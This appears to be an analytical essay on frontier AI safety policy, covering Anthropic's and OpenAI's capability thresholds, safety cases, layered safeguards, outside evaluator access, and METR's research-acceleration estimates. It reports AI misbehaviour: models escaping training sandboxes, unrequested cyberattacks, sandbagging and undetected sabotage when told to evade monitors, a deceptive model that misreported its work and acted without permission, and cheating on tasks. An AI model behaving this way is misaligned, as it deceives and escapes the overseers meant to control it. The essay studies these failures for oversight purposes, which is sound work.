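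Under the 2025 policy, however, Mythos 5 might have crossed the corresponding threshold, which Anthropic defined as substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model could qualify by designing a novel weapon or by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic removed the second route in February 2026 and reworded the threshold again on 26 May, two weeks before it reported on Mythos 5. The published versions do not show whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the older threshold.

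Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. It also placed Opus 5 below the threshold for automated AI research, since the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. In September, Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

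Assessing a new model by comparing it with an old one saves work, but any mistake in the old model's assessment also affects the new one. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, its main argument about Opus 5 fails too.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer requires an affirmative case that a threshold is far away, and it no longer states that an inconclusive answer puts a model in the higher tier. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, states whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risk.

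Anthropic also dropped its general pledge to pause until its safeguards were ready. That pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards it required if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It now promises to delay work only on models capable enough to double the pace of AI progress, and only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead over every competitor. Another is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well.

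Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model, can double the pace of AI progress. Its developer needs six more months to secure it, and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Under the 2025 policy, the developer would have had to wait unless it used the exception for careless rivals and lowered its requirements. Under version 3.0, neither situation applies, so it may continue without an exception. It would have to describe the risk in a Risk Report, which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve if the rival's weak safeguards were a major part of the argument for going ahead.

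The change also affects what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. The 2025 policy required stronger safeguards when Anthropic was unsure about its own model. The promises to delay in version 3.0 depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' models, so Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is unsure about them. It expects that it will often lack this evidence.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

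Anthropic also doubts that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

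The other reasons are political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered the "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models, but its uncertain findings were weak evidence for persuading others to do the same. Meanwhile, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

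The zone of ambiguity explains why the old policy failed to persuade others, but not why Anthropic should stop holding itself to the higher tier when in doubt. Anthropic had already applied the higher tier in this way to Opus 4, and the burden was reasonable. Only the argument about competitors could justify stopping, and the old policy's exception already dealt with part of the competitor problem.

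Critics reply that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as its models approached the levels where it might have had to keep it. Such a promise is most useful when pausing is hard. Anthropic doesn't dispute the timing, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy "*before* we reach these higher levels".

Earlier revisions give the critics some support. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It dropped a commitment of this kind in March 2025, two months before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, saying that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. In May 2025, the month of the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public product than by stealing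 the model. Anthropic had a plausible reason for each change, but each removed an obligation shortly before it would have become difficult to meet.

The old policy did constrain Anthropic at ASL-3. Anthropic built better filters to comply with it, and other companies adopted similar ones. The critics seem right that the pledge to pause is now much weaker, but whether keeping the original pledge would have made the world safer depends on what other developers would have done during a pause.

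### Does doubt count for more when safeguards are cheap?

These cases suggest that developers accept a higher tier more readily when its safeguards are ready or would add little burden. If so, the tier chosen in a doubtful case depends partly on the safeguards, not only on how dangerous the model is. The table shows how well each decision fits this idea.

| Model | Threshold in doubt | Result | Added safeguards | Fits the idea? |
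|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Known weapons | Moved up | Ready, at moderate cost | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Known weapons | Stayed | Ready | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Known weapons | Moved up | In preparation by June | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | Known weapons | Moved up | In use since July | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Moved up | Cost and readiness unclear | Unclear |
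| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated AI research | Stayed | Mostly ready | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel weapons | Stayed | Filters for many more uses | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Novel weapons | Stayed | Same as for Mythos 5 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Moved up | Not ready, and costly | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Novel weapons | Stayed | Same as for Mythos 5 | Yes |

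Opus 4 is the clearest example of preparing early for a higher tier, because Anthropic chose the safeguards before it knew the test results. OpenAI had similarly begun to prepare for its High tier in biology by June 2025, when it described its preparations publicly, a month before it released ChatGPT agent. Both developers still released their models after moving them to the higher tier.

CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, would have required more. In version 3.0, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses for models over this threshold, which would probably block more legitimate biology work. Anthropic also recommended that the whole industry adopt much stronger security at this level, so it would have had to report any gap between that recommendation and its own practice.

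Sonnet 4 shows that having safeguards ready is not enough to move a model to a higher tier. In May 2025, Anthropic had the same filters available for both of its new models but required them only for the one with the worse results, so the strength of the evidence clearly mattered. Cost might also have played a part, since a filter adds proportionally more to the cost of running a smaller model, but Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

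Opus 4.6 is a more awkward exception. The higher tier would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced the year before, and a written case about misalignment, much of which it was already preparing. Moving the model up seems to have required little extra work, yet Anthropic didn't do it. One possible explanation is that the written case would have had to show that the risks were at an acceptable level, while a Sabotage Risk Report could just describe them. Another is that Anthropic really believed the model was below the threshold.

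Astra is an exception in the other direction. Its safeguards were not ready, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. Doubt about the tier was one reason for these delays, but OpenAI had also paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and might have done so whatever tier Astra was in. Because the framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical tier, OpenAI could decide for itself how much work to stop.

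The cases that do fit have other explanations too. Except for Astra, every model that moved up because of doubt moved into the lower of its developer's two main tiers. The safeguards for that tier are cheaper, but models are also more likely to have reached it. Anthropic's policy required it to move Opus 4 up in case of doubt, but Anthropic had removed that requirement before Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The three CB-2 decisions are also not independent, because Anthropic based at least its Opus 5 decision on its view of Mythos 5.

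Six of the ten decisions fit the idea, three don't and one is unclear. This is weak support, especially since the idea came from these same cases. A better test would be a model whose developer is truly unsure of its tier, has no safeguards ready, faces a close competitor and has promised in writing to assume the higher tier when in doubt. Anthropic's old policy could have produced such a case, but the company withdrew the promise before one arose.

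## What must a developer show about its safeguards?

Once a model is in a higher tier, its developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. OpenAI requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI staff first identify how a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each route to harm, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure them and set the performance each must reach. They put the results in the Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient.

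OpenAI's framework treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate dangers. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when people try to trick it, that monitoring will stop misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the company can argue that the model can't do serious harm on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or that it has no access to the tools it would need to cause such harm.

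The clearest evidence of failure would be a safeguard that performs below the level OpenAI's own staff set for it, but the framework doesn't state any of these levels. Suppose Heron's developer follows the same rules and finds that its misuse filter blocks 93% of expert attacks. The filter passes if the staff had required 90% but fails if they had required 95%, so an outsider who sees only the 93% can't tell whether it passed.

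The framework is also vague about evidence that appears after release. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but not to withdraw the model in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. AI Lab Watch replied that the framework never specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Any danger, however large, should be sufficiently minimized, so the phrase doesn't help anyone decide a particular case. The framework also lets OpenAI address a route to harm with just one of the possible arguments, without specifying when one is enough.

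AI Lab Watch considers some of the suggested evidence too weak to meet any demanding standard. For example, OpenAI might point out that users of earlier models rarely got past the safeguards. That would provide little assurance if one determined team could cause a catastrophe by getting past them repeatedly.

The criticism seems right. Requiring staff to set a level of performance imposes discipline, but outsiders can't hold OpenAI to a level they never see. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has since called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards, though no such definitions bind the company yet.

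### Anthropic's equivalent

Anthropic's 2023 policy made failure easier to recognise, because the safeguards failed if expert red-teamers got seriously dangerous help from the product. The ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 had a similar focus. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes them as including protections against theft of the weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. If red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that unlocked detailed help with weapons, Anthropic could hardly claim that its safeguards were working. How much an unsuccessful search showed would depend on how skilled the red-teamers were and how long they tried.

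Anthropic's current policy, which relies on Risk Reports, makes it harder to say what evidence would fail the test. One report might put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%, and Anthropic's executives could approve both if they thought the benefits were large enough. Still, a published estimate lets outsiders see how much risk the company has accepted, which OpenAI's phrase does not.

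Newman and colleagues, like Caputo and colleagues, object to companies alone deciding what is "safe enough". A numerical estimate does not answer this objection, but it would give a government or the public a specific figure to reject.

### How a safety case works

A safety case requires a developer to lay out its whole argument that a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to justify developing or deploying a system.

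A safety case starts with a top claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and supports each smaller claim with evidence. In a simple case for releasing Heron's chat product, the developer might decide that it can accept an average of 0.2 serious misuses a year, or one every five years. A serious misuse here means that a malicious novice gets substantial help with a known biological weapon.

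| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The chat product will allow no more than 0.2 serious misuses a year on average | The four claims below | The failure of any of the four |
| Routes | Malicious users can reach Heron only through the chat product | A review of every access route; attempts by security experts to steal the weights | Another route, such as further training by customers |
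| Attackers | They will make no more than 200 serious attempts a year | Misuse records from earlier models; specialists' estimates | A sharp rise in attempts |
| Safeguards | No more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds | Expert attacks on the complete product | A technique that works repeatedly |
| Upkeep | The developer will notice a serious change and can close the product within a day | Drills and response times | A drill in which nobody responds |

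The "routes" line would have exposed the untested route in Heron's first release. Critics can also challenge a specific claim, such as the figure of 200 attempts, without disputing the rest, and the developer then has to defend that claim.

The format does not set a standard of proof, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Heron's developer chose 0.2 misuses a year, and a regulator might choose a much lower number. A team that wants to release its model can also start with the conclusion and collect only the evidence that supports it, so reviewers need to look for missing evidence as well as check the evidence they are given.

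### Three layers that each miss 10%

Heron's safety case depends heavily on the claim that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Suppose the product has three safeguards, which are refusals, a misuse filter and account monitoring, and each misses 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the proportion of attempts that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

With 200 attempts a year, the developer can expect 0.2 to succeed, which just meets its limit. But if all three safeguards fail on the same attempts, the second and third catch nothing that the first misses. Then 10% of attempts succeed, or 20 a year, which is a hundred times the limit, although each safeguard has the same score as before.

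Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. A request disguised well enough to get past Heron's refusals may also get past a filter trained on similar examples. Suppose that 2% of attempts use a disguise that beats all three safeguards, and that failures on the other attempts are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, but about 2.05% get past all three, or four a year. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that number.

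The developer has to attack the complete product to find out how the layers' failures overlap. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time, it needs 29 failed attacks in a row. To show a success rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A developer that instead tests each layer a few dozen times and multiplies the results is assuming that the layers fail independently, which is the assumption that most needs evidence.

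### What OpenAI offered for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework had no Critical standard, so the company had to work out what safeguards would be sufficient for Astra while building them. It needed to show that malicious users could not use Astra to carry out serious cyberattacks, and that Astra would not carry one out without being asked.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. For everyone else, it relied on refusals, filters and investigations of suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that seemed risky.

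OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company checked whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a harder test, attackers could adapt to Astra's answers and try again, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. It did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its filters, so the results don't show how well the complete product resists attacks.

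OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own by giving it very hard cyber tasks and tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted a break-in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

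Even 54,000 tasks can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks, there is a 58% chance that it won't happen in 54,000. That figure assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. AI Lab Watch had warned that a scheming model might behave differently, and that testing behaviour can't provide strong evidence against scheming. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

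OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can automatically stop an unauthorised action. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

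This matters for the layers argument because a model that can hide its intentions in its written reasoning may mislead both the researchers who test its alignment and the monitors meant to catch it after release, so the two safeguards could fail together. OpenAI's monitoring also uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity. These might catch what the written reasoning leaves out, but OpenAI's account does not show how often both methods miss the same cases. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this weakness on the day of the release. The disclosure also makes its claim that the safeguards are sufficient harder to assess, because OpenAI did not explain how much weaker the monitoring could get before they would no longer be sufficient.

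OpenAI also tested its safeguards against the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that those it used for released products at the time would have prevented it. This is evidence that the safeguards could work, but they did not help in this case because they were not switched on. In a later test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system, so this result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new incident.

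OpenAI reports outside involvement in only some of this work. External red-teamers looked for jailbreaks, and Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, helped test Astra against malicious instructions in web pages and other outside material. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own findings on the Hugging Face break-in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That incident did not involve Astra. OpenAI presents the refusal rates, the break-in tests, the monitoring results and both retrospective tests as its own findings.

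### From release to training

A model that can break out of a test environment may do harm long before its release. METR found that companies commonly promise in their policies to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before safeguards are in place. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide how this applied to work already in progress.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also stopped some research immediately after the break-in, then decided case by case what could safely resume. Under this arrangement, work stayed on hold until someone showed that it was safe, whereas a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped it.

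OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

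An incident on 20 September soon tested these arrangements. A model in training got limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was one of the most serious alerts, they seem to have missed their own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

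OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control fails, output from frontier models also stops. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay apparently came before that.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

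Several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that research leaders would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. If a model turns out to be misaligned, OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace how they have used it, for example to generate training data for another model.

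The vetoes would set a demanding standard, since the team would have to convince every reviewer. But reviewers, like filters, can share a blind spot, and these would all work for OpenAI and read a case prepared by the team that wants to continue. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff. The blogger also wants an attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems sensible, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the alignment layer has failed, and the next attempt might get past the other layers. The blogger thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but that even full compliance would not make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

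The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November require different evidence at each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment.

Before OpenAI's staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it must pass tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work inside the company. Internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's source code and internal messages. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

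These stages match the evidence more closely to the risks. For example, an excellent misuse filter would do little to justify a training run, because the main danger at that point is the model itself, not a malicious customer. 日本時事新聞 describes the kinds of test in detail but gives no pass marks, so it is less clear what result would stop a model at each stage.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

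OpenAI in effect decided that it had not met its own burden of proof. Nobody outside the company had to show that GPT-6.1 Astra would cause harm. The model's tier was not the issue, since the same safeguards might have seemed sufficient for a better-behaved model with identical abilities. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training, so the decision applied only to this version.

It is encouraging that OpenAI cancelled a release and explained why, but the decision was easier than it might have been because customers already had a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision, because the new model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is both a poor product and a safety risk, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel.

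OpenAI explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor. This comparison makes a decline easy to recognise, but it does not establish how well a model must behave. A later version could be more honest than GPT-6 Astra and still not honest enough for the work people give it. To cancel that version's release, OpenAI would need a minimum standard that does not depend on the previous model, and it has not published one.

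## What can outside evaluators establish?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests, and outsiders know only what the company chose to disclose about them. An outside evaluator can run separate tests or check the developer's reasoning. How much it can establish depends on what the developer lets it see, how long it has and what it may publish.

### Who the evaluators are

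Governments run two of the best-known evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their misuse filters, with details of how the filters work and their known failures. Among private organisations, SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and METR tests what they can do on their own. METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

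Some laws require audits, but much outside testing happens only with the developer's consent. The developer also negotiates what the evaluator may publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they use internally. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR states in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (backlist) that the companies had no editorial control over the public version.

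Under these voluntary arrangements, an evaluator's findings don't bind the developer, though they can put pressure on it. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

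METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. If the burden of proof is on the developer, Anthropic should be judged not to have met it, because evidence that appears after a release can't justify the decision to release the model.

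### What each level of access allows

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe three aspects of access: use of the model, information about it, and time for testing.

Evaluators with black-box access can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning. The developer may also provide a helpful-only version or let them switch off the misuse filters. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets them examine and change all of the model's internal activity.

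Suppose Heron gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but one who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate directly how likely that exact answer is. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and evaluators who can inspect the model's internal activity may be able to detect that it is deliberately underperforming.

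Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret a result. A model might fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the developer's hidden instructions prohibit it from helping. An evaluator who can read those instructions is more likely to know which. Developers sometimes share very little information. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful only to someone who trusts OpenAI's account of those results.

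The UK institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels.

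| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts about training data and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Basic assurance; obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Adds model settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 working days | More reliable estimates of ability; targeted tests of safeguards |
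| AL3 | White-box | Adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Probably the most accurate assessment; checks on the developer's own results |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for large improvements. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the outside evaluation. They believe developers could already offer AL2, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days. Even AL1 requires far more time than evaluators had with Sonnet 4.5.

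More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for too little of another. An evaluator who spends a month sending requests to a model may still miss a hidden trigger that someone who could look inside the model might find. An evaluator who receives a thousand pages of documents can't make much use of them in three days.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An expert can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, and evaluators who work with several companies may carry ideas between them. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

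### Why finding nothing proves little

An outside evaluator needs only one success to show that a model can do something. If the evaluator gets a model to break into a well-defended computer, negative results from the developer's own tests don't refute that. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it and found that the model sometimes carried out simulated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's own break-in tests had recorded no attempts by the model, which shows why a second tester with different scenarios is useful.

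When an evaluator finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may have used poor prompts, had too little time or lacked access to the most capable version.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Heron has a dangerous ability. An evaluator with a week of black-box access would find the ability 40% of the time if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. If this evaluator finds nothing, the chance that Heron has the ability falls only to about 20%. With much better access, the evaluator would find the ability 90% of the time if it exists, and finding nothing would lower the chance to about 4%.

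The right to publish matters too. Suppose the better evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish, and the developer would block half of all warnings. An outsider who hears no warning should still think there is about a 19% chance that Heron is dangerous, so the restriction removes nearly all the public benefit of the evaluator's better access. A developer that cites an evaluator's silence as evidence of safety should therefore have to show what the evaluator could see and whether it was free to publish.

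### One model with three time horizons

Even an evaluator with freedom and good access can produce an ambiguous result. On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. One measure was the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

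An example shows how scoring can matter this much. Suppose Heron tries a 50-hour task 100 times. It succeeds without cheating 40 times, cheats 30 times and fails 30 times. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, Heron's success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is below 50 hours. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 57%, and if it counts them as successes, the rate is 70%. Both of these rates put the horizon above 50 hours.

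None of these scoring rules is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as failure seems reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. It is less suitable for deciding a tier, where underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Suppose a higher tier began at 40 hours. A developer that had to show its model was below the threshold could not use METR's results to do so, because two of the three figures are above 40 hours. If someone else had to show that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer could cite the third figure, 11.3 hours, to keep the model in the lower tier. More test runs would not settle the dispute, because it would be about the scoring rule.

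### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In September 2026, the company found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its research pace. On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which at first seems to contradict the company's finding.

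METR had unusually close access to Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw test results for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

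thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusion. In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

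That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's finding don't measure quite the same thing. METR's factor of two includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's finding was only about acceleration caused by AI. METR made a separate and very uncertain estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about

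1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times.

Anthropic could therefore be right that AI has not caused a doubling, even if METR is right about the overall pace. But if the true acceleration is threefold, the same calculation gives 2.6, and AI has more than doubled the pace. The calculation is rough because it assumes AI's contribution can simply be added to the others.

The two findings also cover different tasks and periods. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities in aggregate, while METR's index measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that this could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models, one of which finished training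 only in September or October.

METR's second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses Anthropic's own claims more directly. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested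 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In this case, evaluators with inside access could see how close and uncertain the result was, which outsiders could not have found on their own. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left this out. Under the policy Anthropic dropped in February, that uncertainty could have moved the models into a higher tier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

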